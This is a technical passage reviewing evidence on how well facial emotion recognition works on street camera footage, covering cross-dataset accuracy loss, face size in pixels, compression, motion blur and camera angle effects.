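Li and Deng tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of seven datasets a face came from. They aligned the faces, described each by the directions of its edges, and trained the classifier on 500 faces per dataset. It identified the right dataset 79% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. CK+ and Oulu-CASIA were especially easy to identify. The pictures in each dataset evidently have recognisable features in common, which a network can come to rely on.

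Overlap between the people in the training and test pictures may also distort the comparison. Suresh and colleagues report splitting most laboratory datasets into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test pictures, but do not mention keeping each person in only one portion. JAFFE shows only ten women, so the same women almost certainly appear in both training and test pictures. That would inflate the 90.9% accuracy of the network trained on JAFFE and exaggerate how much accuracy the other networks lost.

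Li and Deng did keep the people in the training images out of the test images. Their networks averaged 63.8% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 39.4% on others. This loss of 24 points is smaller than the 34 points in the round robin, but the two studies used different datasets and methods, so keeping people separate may not be the reason.

It is impossible to work out from these experiments how much of the accuracy loss comes from posing, because no two of the twelve datasets differ in posing alone. Even SFEW, the apparent counterpart to KDEF, shows actors performing in films. Krumhuber and colleagues found a 10-point gap for FACET between posed and spontaneous videos that were filmed in similar ways. That gap comes closer to isolating the effect of posing, but it concerns only one product.

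### Three commercial services

Commercial services have to handle unfamiliar pictures, because customers can send any face without saying where the picture came from. Suresh and colleagues tested Amazon Rekognition, Megvii's Face++ and Microsoft Azure. On average, the services scored about 25 points below networks trained on the dataset being tested. The average shortfall was 30 points for Rekognition, 25 for Face++ and 17 for Azure, but the Azure results cover only seven of the twelve datasets.

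Those networks had the advantage of training on pictures from the same dataset, but the services also did poorly compared with a network trained only on the eleven other datasets. Its average accuracy was 65.6%, only 10.8 points below that of the networks trained on the same dataset.

Part of Rekognition's shortfall comes from its lack of a "neutral" label. It could not classify any neutral face correctly, and neutral faces make up 22% of the RAF-DB test pictures and 41% in Aff-Wild2. Other services failed to detect some faces. Face++ found no face in 67.9% of the FER-2013 test pictures, for reasons Suresh and colleagues could not identify, and Azure found none in 14.8% of the RAF-DB test pictures.

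Microsoft withdrew Azure's emotion recognition on 21 June 2022, while the study was under way. One of its stated reasons was that the link between facial expression and emotional state could not be generalised across uses, regions and demographic groups. The other two services may have changed a good deal since the test, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they perform now.

### Newer networks

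ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and accuracy on the standard datasets has risen since. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) tested whether three newer networks, each presented by its developers as state of the art, also do better on unfamiliar data. They trained POSTER++, DAN and DMUE each on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, another web-collected dataset, and tested each network on all three datasets.

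POSTER++ was the most accurate model, averaging 77% on the dataset it had trained on and 58% on the other two. DAN fell from 66% to about 50%, and DMUE from 69% to 53%.

Turnbull and colleagues tested a network with 303 million weights on AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus. Before they applied any adaptation method, its accuracy averaged 81% on the dataset it was trained on and 63% on the others. AffectNet and RAF-DB appear in all three studies, so the results can be roughly compared over time.

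| Network | RAF-DB faces, trained on RAF-DB | RAF-DB faces, trained on AffectNet | AffectNet faces, trained on AffectNet | AffectNet faces, trained on RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Suresh and colleagues) | 85.3 | 79.8 | 55.8 | 45.3 |
| POSTER++ (Jamróz and colleagues) | 92 | 75 | 67 | 49 |
| 303-million-weight network (Turnbull and colleagues) | 92.9 | 72.2 | 66.2 | 49.5 |

The newer networks gained 7 to 11 points on the dataset they were trained on. On the other dataset, they gained about 4 points in one direction and lost 5 to 8 in the other. The drop in accuracy between these two datasets has therefore widened, from 5 points to 17–21 on RAF-DB faces and from 10 points to 17–18 on AffectNet faces.

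The three studies prepared their data differently, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. For example, Turnbull and colleagues used only about 37,000 AffectNet pictures, which may have hurt their network on RAF-DB. That explanation doesn't apply to POSTER++, since Jamróz and colleagues used a version of AffectNet with 291,651 pictures.

Extra training data did not reliably help the larger network either. It scored 81.0% on RAF-DB after training on FERPlus alone, but 77.0% when Turnbull and colleagues added AffectNet. On the other two test datasets, the better single source also beat the combination of two. The benefit of size in the round robin is therefore an average over many combinations, and a vendor's product trained on several datasets may not perform better on a new one.

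Accuracy also hides some of the newer networks' weaknesses. POSTER++, trained and tested on ExpW, where most faces are happy or neutral, reached 73% accuracy, but its F1 score averaged over the seven labels was only 0.50.

POSTER++ uses both the image and the positions of facial landmarks. Georgiou and colleagues note that methods using landmarks or action units are over-represented among the best published results, but that nobody has yet tested how they affect generalisation across datasets.

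*Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) compares networks trained on a single labelled dataset with a model that learned to match faces to written captions. Without training on labels from AffectNet or RAF-DB, the model scored 51.9% on AffectNet, matching the best of nine methods trained on RAF-DB. It scored 67.0% on RAF-DB, below the 72.7% of the best method trained on AffectNet. Both scores are far below what networks achieve when trained and tested on the same dataset.

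General-purpose models that accept both pictures and text did no better in 2025. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 11,072 pictures from RAF-DB, FERPlus, AffectNet and SFEW. The best, Gemini-2.5-Flash, labelled 61.6% correctly. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored about 23%, largely because they tended to answer "neutral" when a face was blurry. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the scores don't carry over to them. Any successor is still worth testing for the same tendency, because it would make a crowd in poor street footage appear calm.

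Accuracy also drops for networks that use video. *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026) reports that a video network trained on DFEW scored 77.9% on clips from that dataset and 43.5% on clips from FERV39k. The scores come from different test sets, so some of the 34-point difference may be because FERV39k is harder.

### Close-ups are not street footage

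All these experiments compare one collection of fairly clear faces with another. Web and film pictures vary in light, angle and background, but most are close-ups that somebody chose to take or publish. Of the datasets above, ExpW may come closest to street camera footage in face size, with faces ranging from 180 by 180 pixels down to 23 by 23. Jamróz and colleagues give no separate result for the small ones.

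Researchers also remove some of the faces that a street camera would capture. Gaya-Morey and colleagues excluded every picture in which their detector found no face and every head turned about 90 degrees or more, so their scores cover only the remaining faces.

In the same study, four of the 24 datasets aimed to capture spontaneous reactions, and the networks did badly on all four even after training on them, with F1 scores between 0.22 and 0.48. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to using single frames from video, because a person in a clip labelled "surprise" doesn't look surprised throughout. Two of these datasets show only children and one shows only elderly people, so age may also have played a part.

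Measuring the loss on street footage directly would require faces from real surveillance cameras, labeled by expression. Large collections of surveillance faces exist, but they were built for identifying people. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) introduced QMUL-SurvFace, which contains 463,507 low-resolution faces of 15,573 people, taken from real surveillance videos and images of the general public. The faces are labeled by identity, not expression.

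SCface is smaller and more controlled. According to *Real Time Surveillance for Low Resolution and Limited-Data Scenarios* (2018), it shows 130 people filmed indoors by five commercial surveillance cameras mounted above head height, and its main purpose is also to test face recognition. None of the cross-dataset studies described here tested a recogniser on street-camera faces with expression labels, though a company or research group may hold such a collection.

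## How many pixels a street camera puts on a face

A buyer can use a street camera's resolution, viewing angle and position to calculate how large faces will be in its footage, without needing any labelled footage. Researchers have also measured how accuracy falls as faces get smaller, nearly always by shrinking larger pictures.

### Distance, viewing angle and height

A camera's picture has a fixed number of pixels from left to right. The further away a person is, the wider the strip of street those pixels have to cover, and the fewer of them fall on the face. For a camera with horizontal viewing angle θ and a person at distance d:

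scene width = 2 · d · tan(θ / 2)

pixels per metre = image width in pixels / scene width

face width in pixels = pixels per metre × 0.15

An adult face is about 0.15 m wide. Suppose a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and its viewing angle is 90 degrees. The tangent of half that angle is 1, so at 5 m the scene is 10 m wide, which gives 192 pixels per metre and a face about 29 pixels wide. At 15 m the scene is 30 m wide, which gives 64 pixels per metre and a face about 10 pixels wide. A camera with 3,840 pixels across, usually sold as "4K", doubles these pixel counts with the same viewing angle.

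Street cameras are also mounted above head height. If the lens is 4 m above the pavement and the face is at 1.6 m, the face is 2.4 m below the lens. The line from the lens to the face then slopes down at an angle of arctan(2.4 / d), where d is the horizontal distance between them in metres.

| Distance along the ground | Downward angle | Face width, 1,920-pixel camera | Face width, 3,840-pixel camera |
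|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 26° | 29 pixels | 58 pixels |
| 10 m | 13° | 14 pixels | 29 pixels |
| 15 m | 9° | 10 pixels | 19 pixels |

Near faces get the most pixels, but the camera films them from well above, which can change how an expression looks. Distant faces appear closer to frontal but are tiny. For the face of the woman at the crossing to be 40 pixels wide on the 1,920-pixel camera, she has to be within 3.6 m of the lens in a straight line, and the camera then looks down on her at about 42 degrees. With the 3,840-pixel camera, she can be 7.2 m away, and the angle is about 19 degrees.

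A narrower lens puts more pixels on a distant face without steepening the camera's downward angle, but it covers less of the street. With a 30-degree field of view, the 1,920-pixel camera puts 36 pixels on a face 15 m away, still at a downward angle of only 9 degrees, but its picture at that distance is 8 m wide instead of 30 m.

The table slightly overstates the pixel count for near faces. The formula uses distance along the direction the camera points, and a camera pointing down at a face 5 m away along the ground is 5.5 m from it, which reduces 29 pixels to 26. Faces can lose more pixels after the picture leaves the sensor, if a 3,840-pixel camera sends the software a 1,920-pixel video stream or the software shrinks each frame to save computing time. The formula should therefore use the width of the frames the face detector receives.

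The 2015 edition of the video surveillance standard EN 62676-4 lists the pixel density a human operator needs for various tasks: 25 pixels per metre to detect that someone is there, 62.5 to observe details such as distinctive clothing, 125 to recognise a person they have seen before, and 250 to identify a stranger beyond reasonable doubt. The 1,920-pixel camera reaches the recognition level at 5 m and only just reaches the observation level at 15 m. The 3,840-pixel camera reaches the identification level at 5 m and only just reaches the recognition level at 15 m. None of these levels concerns facial expressions, and a camera can meet the observation level with faces nine pixels wide.

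Faces from real surveillance cameras are about as small as the formula suggests. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* reports that faces in the QMUL-SurvFace collection average 20 pixels wide and 24 high, with widths from 5 to 106 pixels. These figures cover only the faces found by a detector specialised in tiny faces, which detected a face in 52.6% of the 881,065 pictures of people. The remaining pictures include faces that were too blurred, too dark or turned too far away.

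### Tian's shrunken faces

In 2004, most facial expression systems were built for faces more than 200 pixels wide. That year, Tian's *Evaluation of Face Resolution for Expression Analysis* tested smaller faces by shrinking pictures from the Cohn-Kanade database, the predecessor of CK+, in four steps. The people in the pictures had posed directly in front of the camera.

Tian compared two ways of describing a face. Appearance features use a bank of image filters to capture skin texture, such as wrinkles and furrows. Geometric features capture the positions of facial parts, in this case the centres of the eyes, the inner ends of the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth. A small neural network then classified each face as one of six emotions. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

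| Head size in pixels | Faces found by the two detectors | Appearance features | Geometric features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 × 384 | 100 | 91.7 | 74.0 | 93.2 |
| 144 × 192 | 100 | 92.2 | 73.8 | 93.0 |
| 72 × 96 | 100 | 91.6 | 72.9 | 92.8 |
| 36 × 48 | 100 | 77.6 | 61.3 | 89.0 |
| 18 × 24 | 0 | 68.2 | – | – |

Accuracy changed little until the head was smaller than 72 by 96 pixels. At 36 by 48, it fell 14 points with appearance features alone, but only 4 when they were combined with geometric features. At 18 by 24, neither face detector found any faces, and the six facial points could no longer be measured. The 68.2% accuracy at that size therefore presumably depends on face positions carried over from the larger versions.

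The distance between the eyes can be used to compare these face sizes with a street camera's. Tian aligned the faces so that the eyes were 13 pixels apart in faces of 36 by 48 pixels and about 7 apart in faces of 18 by 24. An adult's eyes are about 6.3 cm apart, so the 1,920-pixel camera puts 12 pixels between them at 5 m and 4 at 15 m. Faces at 5 m are therefore about the size at which Tian's accuracy began to drop, and faces at 15 m are smaller than any Tian tested.

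The experiment was also easier than street footage in ways unrelated to face size. To compute the appearance features, Tian subtracted a neutral picture of the same person from the expressive one, leaving only the change. A street camera has no neutral picture of a passer-by to subtract. The same people could appear in both the training and test pictures, and Tian removed sequences with very faint expressions.

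Recognition of individual facial movements suffered more at low resolution than recognition of whole expressions. With appearance features, accuracy for 14 individual action units fell from 90.7% at full size to 58.2% at the smallest size, a loss of 33 points, compared with 24 for the six emotions. This is a problem for street use because everyday emotion often shows in only one or two small movements.

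### What people can read in a small face

People can recognise facial expressions from few pixels. In *The resolution of facial expressions of emotion*, Du and Martinez (2011) reduced the number of pixels in pictures of expressions but kept their size on the screen constant, at roughly that of a face a metre and a half away. Recognition suffered in practice only below 20 by 30 pixels. Observers consistently mistook each expression for the same few others, and a tendency to mistake one emotion for another did not imply the reverse. Such errors don't cancel out when the labels for a crowd are added up.

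Which emotions survive is clearer from a later experiment. Guo, Soornack and Settle, in *Expression-dependent susceptibility to face distortions in processing of facial expressions of emotion*, showed 26 students posed faces from KDEF at four resolutions, enlarged to the same size on the screen. At 48 by 64 pixels the students did about as well as at 384 by 512. Below that, the result depended on the emotion:

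| Emotion | 24 × 32 pixels | 12 × 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | no measurable loss | no measurable loss |
| Surprise | no measurable loss | less accurate |
| Sadness, anger, fear, disgust | less accurate | less accurate |

A broad smile or an open mouth changes much of the face, which is probably why a dozen pixels can still convey it. The students also rated sad, angry, frightened and disgusted faces as less intense at the two lower resolutions, but their ratings of happy faces did not change. A small angry face therefore tends to look less angry and is harder to classify.

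These results set a rough limit for people looking at frontal, fully posed expressions. Guo and colleagues had observers choose from six emotions with no neutral option, so the experiment didn't measure how often people see an emotion in a small face that has none. On a street, where most faces are probably neutral, that mistake would matter most. The limit also doesn't apply to software, which may fail on faces people can still read or pick up patterns people miss.

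### Newer networks, size by size

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resolution Guidance for Facial Expression Recognition*, provide the most detailed figures for a modern network. They took the aligned faces in RAF-DB, which are 100 by 100 pixels, and shrank them to a half, a quarter, a sixth and an eighth of that width. They then trained copies of ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 used in the cross-dataset experiments, on different sizes or mixtures of sizes. They enlarged each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before feeding it to the network. The table shows the percentage accuracy for each width of test face.

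| Trained on faces of | 100 pixels | 50 pixels | 25 pixels | 17 pixels | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels only | 89.2 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 65.4 | 56.2 |
| 50 pixels only | 87.0 | 88.2 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| The tested size only | 89.2 | 88.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 76.9 |
| All five sizes mixed | 85.9 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 81.0 | 77.2 |

The network trained only on full-size faces scored 33 points lower on 12-pixel faces than on 100-pixel faces. Most of this loss came from its unfamiliarity with small faces, since a network trained on 12-pixel faces scored 76.9% on them, recovering 21 of the 33 points. The remaining 12 points were lost because 12-pixel faces contain less detail, at least for this network and this way of training it.

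The 25-pixel column is the closest match for the 1,920-pixel camera at 5 m. At 15 m, faces from that camera are narrower than any in the table. Wang and colleagues also tested some smaller sizes. At 8 pixels, the network trained on full-size faces scored 37.1%, about what a program would score by calling every face happy. The network trained on all five sizes scored 58.3%, though it had never trained on faces that small.

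Mixing the sizes lowers accuracy on full-size faces by about 3 points. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate network for each size and a sorting network that sends each picture to one of them. The combination scored 89.2% at 100 pixels and 77.4% at 12, matching or slightly beating the best single option at each size. However, the sorting network only had to distinguish five exact sizes, all made by the same shrinking procedure. Faces on a street come in every size in between. The width of the detector's box would be enough to sort them by size, but two faces of the same width can differ a good deal in sharpness, which the box doesn't measure.

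The test images behind these accuracies also include many happy faces. If software can still recognize happiness in small images as well as people can, its accuracy on the other emotions at 12 pixels must be below the overall 56.2%. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so this is a guess.

Another test of training on several sizes has a less certain result. In *MAFER*, Massoli, Cafarelli and colleagues (2021) first trained a network on pictures randomly shrunk to as little as 16 pixels on the shorter side, shrinking them more often as training went on. They then trained it further on the target dataset. The network was more accurate than a base network that skipped the first stage, scoring 72.3% rather than 60.8% on FER-2013, 88.1% rather than 77.1% on RAF-DB, and 96.7% rather than 59.8% on Oulu-CASIA.

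Massoli and colleagues attribute these gains to the varied sizes, but they tested each dataset only at its own resolution: 48 pixels for FER-2013, 100 for RAF-DB and a mixture for Oulu-CASIA. The gain on RAF-DB's fairly large faces was almost as big as the gain on FER-2013's small ones, which would be odd if the training mainly helped with small faces. The base network also had no first stage of training on additional pictures and learned at a tenth of the speed in the second stage, so some of its poor performance may reflect too little training.

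### A small picture is not the same as a distant face

Training on FER-2013, which consists of 48-by-48-pixel crops, may not prepare a recogniser for small street faces. In the 50-pixel row of the table above, training on 50-pixel faces helped at 50 pixels but barely at 25, and at 12 pixels it did slightly worse than training on full-size faces.

The other reason is that FER-2013's crops are shrunken web photographs, not distant faces. Let x be a sharp, detailed view of a face and S the step that reduces it to a few pixels. The two kinds of picture are then roughly:

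shrunken close-up = S(x)

street face = C(S(B(x)) + n)

B is the blur from the lens and from movement, n is random noise from the sensor, and C is video compression. Web photographs have all three too, but the damage occurs at full size, and shrinking the picture then hides most of it. If a face 480 pixels wide is reduced to 48, each new pixel averages about 100 old ones. This makes the noise ten times weaker if it varies independently from pixel to pixel. Blur that spread over five pixels now covers half of one.

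Each pixel of a distant face on a street camera comes almost directly from the sensor, so its noise is not averaged away as it would be if a large close-up were shrunk. Compression also acts on the face when it is already small. To enlarge a 29-pixel face to 224 pixels, the recogniser then stretches each pixel almost eightfold, which turns a single noisy pixel into a soft blotch that may resemble a shadow beside the mouth. Networks trained on shrunken close-ups encounter few such blotches, so they are unlikely to learn to ignore them.

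Nearly all the evidence on face size comes from clean pictures shrunk by computer. Tian, Guo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used such pictures, as did Massoli and colleagues in the first stage of their training. The faces in Oulu-CASIA were recorded at different sizes, but in a laboratory. The accuracies in the tables above are therefore better read as upper estimates for street faces of the same width.

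The true figures for expressions would be lower by an unknown amount, but face recognition gives some indication of its size. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* reports that tests on artificially shrunken faces do not reflect the difficulty of real surveillance faces. CentreFace, one of the networks tested, ranked the right person first in 65.2% of searches on a collection of web photographs and in 29.9% on QMUL-SurvFace. The two tests differ in more than picture quality, and identifying a person requires different details from reading an expression. Still, if real surveillance pictures damage the details that distinguish two people, they probably also damage subtle signs of expression, such as a slightly tightened lip.

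### Compression

Cameras compress video because the raw pictures would overload the network and the storage. If the 1,920-pixel camera records 25 frames a second, each 1,080 pixels high, and sends 4 million bits a second, each frame of about 2 million pixels gets an average of 160,000 bits. Spreading those bits evenly would give a face 29 pixels wide and 40 high about 90 of them per frame. The picture is better than that figure suggests, because compression software reuses unchanged parts of earlier frames and spends more bits on parts that move. But in a crowd nearly everything moves, and the software saves bits by discarding fine detail first. H.264, a common compression format, works on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so most of a face at 15 m can fall within one block.

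Morjan and Cojocar (2025), in *Automatic Emotion Recognition from Videos*, measured how compression affects POSTER++ and DAN, two of the networks that Jamróz and colleagues had tested across datasets. They converted one video of a single person speaking for 9 minutes and 24 seconds into 65 versions that differed in file type, frame size and bitrate (bits per second). Because they had no true emotion labels, they counted how often each network returned the same label as it had for the best version (720 pixels high, 1,000 kilobits a second). The table shows the percentage of matching labels among frames in which the detector found the face.

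| Frame height | Kilobits per second | Compression format | POSTER++ | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 500 | H.264 | 90.4 | 94.2 |
| 720 | 128 | H.264 | 84.8 | 91.9 |
| 480 | 500 | H.264 | 83.9 | 92.0 |
| 360 | 128 | H.264 | 83.1 | 91.4 |
| 720 | 128 | Theora | 58.3 | 74.2 |
| 360 | 1,000 | H.263 | 47.7 | 64.6 |

Halving the bitrate at full frame size changed POSTER++'s label in about one frame in ten. Stronger compression and smaller frames raised this to about one in six with H.264. Two older formats did far more damage. Bitrate hardly mattered in one of them, H.263, so its poor result must have a cause other than compression strength. A buyer with an old camera system should check which format it uses.

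Agreement between labels doesn't measure accuracy, because a changed label may be a new error or may correct an old one, and an unchanged label may have been wrong all along. The experiment covers one person, apparently at close range, and Morjan and Cojocar don't report the width of the face in pixels. They suggest a minimum face height of about 50 pixels, but their results can't confirm that figure without face sizes. Faces on a street are probably smaller and move more, so the footage would have less facial detail even before compression.

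The networks' confidence scores barely reflected the changes in their labels. POSTER++'s average confidence was 0.86 on the best version and 0.84 on the Theora version in the table, although 42% of its labels had changed. Discarding low-confidence labels would therefore have removed few of the affected frames. The face detector's results changed more visibly, and in the H.263 version at 1,000 kilobits it found a face in only 73% as many frames as in the best version.

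### Motion blur

A moving face blurs while the sensor collects light for a frame. Someone who walks across the view at 1.4 m per second moves 2.8 cm during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. On the 1,920-pixel camera, this makes a blur of about 5 pixels at 5 m and 2 pixels at 15 m. The blur is nearly a fifth of the face's width at both distances, and a camera with twice as many pixels would not change that proportion. People walking straight towards the camera blur much less.

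None of the experiments on networks described above isolates motion blur, so its effect on a recogniser's accuracy is uncertain. Guo and colleagues found that blur had little effect on human observers as long as the picture kept detail as fine as 15 pairs of light and dark stripes. Showing 15 pairs takes at least 30 pixels, about the width of a face 5 m from the 1,920-pixel camera. By that measure, a face at that distance has just enough detail when the person stands still and too little when they walk across the view. The comparison is loose because the experiment blurred otherwise clean faces, and because movement smears a face in only one direction.

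Better hardware reduces blur only if it allows a shorter exposure. At 1/200 of a second, the same walker moves 7 mm, less than a twentieth of the width of the face. But a shorter exposure collects less light, so the camera has to amplify a weaker signal, which makes noise more visible. This hardly matters in daylight, but after dark the operator has to choose between blurred faces and noisy ones.

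## Camera angle, light and covered faces

A recogniser can misclassify the expression on even a large, sharp face. The example camera is 4 m above the pavement, so it films everyone from above, and a relaxed face can look angry from that angle. Sunlight adds shadows under the brows, and hats, masks and other pedestrians can hide part or all of the face.

### Why brows look lower from above

Take a point on a face at height y that protrudes forwards by a distance z. A camera looking down at an angle φ shows this point at:

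height in the picture = y · cos φ − z · sin φ

Points that protrude further from the face shift further down in the picture. The brows sit on a ridge in front of the eyes, so they shift towards the eyes. The table shows this effect for a brow 2 cm above the eye and 1 cm in front of it. The last column shows how much the gap between brow and eye would shrink if the face were flat.

| Distance along the ground | Downward angle | Visible gap between brow and eye | Shrinkage | Shrinkage on a flat face |
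|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 9° | 1.8 cm | 9% | 1% |
| 10 m | 13° | 1.7 cm | 14% | 3% |
| 5 m | 26° | 1.4 cm | 31% | 10% |
| 2.7 m | 42° | 0.8 cm | 59% | 26% |

A face also curves backwards from the middle to the sides. When a neutral face is seen from above, this curvature makes the outer ends of the brows appear to drop less than the inner ends, so the brows form a V. Low, V-shaped brows are the visible sign of AU4, a muscle movement in the textbook expression of anger. The same curvature makes the corners of the mouth appear to turn up, as in a faint smile.

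Bowing the head has the same effect as raising the camera because both increase the pitch, the rotation of the face up or down relative to the camera. If someone 10 m away bows their head by 20 degrees to read a phone, the pitch is 33 degrees, more than for a person 5 m away who looks straight ahead.

### What people see in a tilted face

Seen from above or below, a neutral face's brows and mouth give conflicting signals, so geometry alone can't predict how the face will look. In *Angle of Regard*, Kappas, Hess and colleagues (1994) expected the mouth to determine the impression, so they predicted that neutral faces would look happier from above and sadder from below.

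In one study, researchers filmed four actors with three cameras at once, one level with the face, one 40 degrees above it and one 40 degrees below. Sixteen students watched 72 clips of neutral, happy and disgusted faces and rated each clip for several emotions on a scale from 0 to 5. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, neutral faces generally looked more negative and less happy from above than from below. Happy faces also looked less happy from above, and disgusted faces looked more disgusted.

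The reported test statistics for neutral faces correspond to a partial eta squared (an effect size between 0 and 1) of about 0.36 for sadness and 0.32 for happiness. These values are large, but they reflect how consistently the ratings shifted, not by how many points. The size of the shift also varied between actors. Kappas and colleagues suggest that eye socket depth matters, which fits the formula above because a deeper socket puts the brow further in front of the eye.

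A second experiment used a line drawing of a neutral face, rotated in steps of 5 degrees, up to 30 degrees each way. Nineteen raters judged the whole face, the upper half and the lower half separately. Seen from above, the whole face and the upper half looked angrier. The lower half alone looked happier, as originally predicted, but the raters ignored the mouth when they could see the brows.

In one experiment, the filmed faces looked sadder from above than from below, but in the other, the drawing looked sadder from below. The finding that a high camera makes a neutral face look more negative is therefore better supported than any claim about which negative emotion people will see.

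Much smaller angles can change an impression. Witkower and Tracy's *A Facial-Action Imposter* (2019) covers five studies with 1,517 participants in total. In one, 101 participants rated computer-generated neutral faces as more dominant when the faces were tilted down 10 degrees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Downward Head Tilt Can Make People Seem More Dominant*. The pattern was the same when 570 participants rated photographs of real people. The effect remained when participants could see only the eyes and brows, and disappeared when only the eyes and brows were hidden.

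Witkower, Hill and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Is a downwards head tilt a cross-cultural signal of dominance?* with 119 Mayangna adults in Nicaragua, most of whom had little contact with Western media. Participants saw a level and a tilted version of the same neutral face, and 84% chose the tilted one as more dominant (95% confidence interval 76% to 90%). When they saw only the eyes and brows, 72% chose the tilted version (63% to 80%). Guessing would give 50%. Participants always saw the eyes and brows first, so repetition may explain why the whole head produced the stronger result.

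After studying dominance, which is not one of a recogniser's seven labels, Witkower and Tracy tested emotional expressions. Solis-Moreira (2020) reports in *Head tilt plays an important role in communicating emotions* that a slight downward tilt made angry faces look angrier and made expressions of surprise, disgust, fear and happiness look weaker. The result for disgust conflicts with that of Kappas and colleagues, who used an angle of 40 degrees.

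The faces in the dominance experiments looked straight at the viewer, but pedestrians rarely look into a street camera. People reading their phones also lower their eyelids, which changes the eye region in a way these experiments did not test.

### Measured effects on software

Noldus, which makes FaceReader, warns in *Questions & answers FaceReader Masterclass* (2026) that the software has a similar small bias towards "angry" when the camera is on top of a monitor and towards "surprised" when it is below. A camera 12 cm above the eyes of someone sitting 60 cm away looks down at about 11 degrees, much like the street camera at 10 to 15 m. Noldus doesn't quantify the bias.

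The direction fits the geometry, since brows look lowered from above and raised from below. Noldus also points out that people tend to tilt their heads when they show these emotions, so a recogniser trained on such faces could learn to treat the tilt itself as a sign of emotion. Witkower and Tracy's later work gives this some support, because their participants spontaneously lowered their heads more often when showing anger. The geometry and the learned link between tilt and emotion may both contribute.

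Noldus recommends calibration where the bias is a problem. If calibration requires a picture of each person's resting face, a street camera can't provide one.

By default, FaceReader accepts faces with up to 30 degrees each of pitch and yaw, the rotation to the left or right. Someone 5 m from the street camera reaches the pitch limit by bowing their head only 4 degrees. The user can widen the limits, but the software then labels faces it would otherwise reject.

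In *Viewpoint Robustness of Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems*, Namba and colleagues (2021) measured how yaw affects three programs that detect action units. Four cameras, placed at 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees to the side, simultaneously filmed each of 12 people copying photographs of six emotional expressions. The researchers compared each program's output with the judgments of two trained human coders.

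- **FaceReader** did about equally well up to 30 degrees and much worse at 45. It also failed to analyse 12 of the 72 pictures at 45 degrees, compared with none from the front.
- **OpenFace**, a free program, was the most accurate overall but lost accuracy gradually as the face turned away.
- **Py-Feat**, also free, was the least accurate and showed no significant change with angle.

A small loss between angles, like Py-Feat's, may simply mean that a program performs poorly from the front. At 45 degrees, FaceReader did especially badly on raised brows, raised upper eyelids and an open mouth, which together make up the textbook expression of surprise. OpenFace lost accuracy mainly around the mouth. The test used version 7 of FaceReader, while the 2026 guidance describes version 10, so the current program may do better.

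These results cover action units, but pose also affects emotion recognition. The *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017) assessed competing algorithms on web pictures and combined pitch and yaw into one measure of pose. It reports that pose had a significant effect on both action unit detection and emotion recognition.

Valstar, Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues (2017), in *FERA 2017*, separated pitch from yaw by rotating each three-dimensional recording of people reacting to emotional tasks into nine views. They trained their baseline program on only the frontal view and the view with 20 degrees of pitch. The table gives the program's average F1 score for ten action units on the test recordings. All the pitched faces were tilted in the same direction.

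| Pitch | Turned 40° to one side | Not turned | Turned 40° to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 20° | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 40° | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The program found and tracked the face in at least 98% of frames for seven of the views, but in only 73% and 85% for the two views that combined 40 degrees of pitch with a 40-degree turn. It could also track a face in every frame and still misread it. This happened in the view with the lowest score, 0.26, probably because the program put the facial landmarks in the wrong places. The same faces turned equally far to the other side scored 0.45, so a product can be much worse at reading one side of the face than the other.

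This program could barely detect lowered brows (AU4), which a face filmed from above appears to have. Its F1 score for them stayed below 0.06 in every view, including the frontal one.

*Automated Pain Detection from Facial Expressions using FACS* (2018) gives two likely reasons for losses at large angles. Software often fails to track landmarks on a strongly turned face. It also aligns faces by warping them into a standard position, which helps with frontal faces but distorts strongly turned ones.

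The angle at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the system and how it was trained. Tősér, Jeni and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Facial Action Unit Detection Under Large Head Poses*, put it at 15 to 20 degrees for earlier action unit detectors, a smaller angle than Namba and colleagues found for FaceReader. A network trained on all nine FERA views, described in *Facial Action Unit Detection Using Attention and Relation Learning* (2018), scored 55.2 out of 100 from the front, 55.1 at 20 degrees of pitch and 54.2 at 40 degrees. The test used only angles the network had trained on, whereas pedestrians are seen from every angle in between.

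### Why software can't simply undo the angle

Some programs try to remove the effect of angle by fitting a three-dimensional model to the face. They treat the face as a neutral shape X̄ plus a displacement ΔX for the expression, with a rotation R for the pose:

observed face = R · (X̄ + ΔX), projected onto a flat picture

If a program could find R exactly, whatever remained would be the expression. *Can Facial Pose and Expression Be Separated with Weak Perspective Camera?* (Sariyanidi, Zampella and colleagues, 2020) shows that a common shortcut, the weak perspective camera, prevents this. The shortcut gives every part of the face the same scale, whereas in a real photograph nearer parts appear slightly larger than more distant ones.

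The error is small. If the nose is 10 cm nearer than the ears and the face is 5.5 m from the lens, the nose appears about 2% larger than it would at the distance of the ears. But the fitting program adjusts rotation and expression together to match the model to the picture as closely as possible. When rotation can't remove a small mismatch, the program can often reduce it by adding some expression. Sariyanidi and colleagues prove that, except in an unlikely special case, the best fit to a rotated neutral face includes an expression the face doesn't have.

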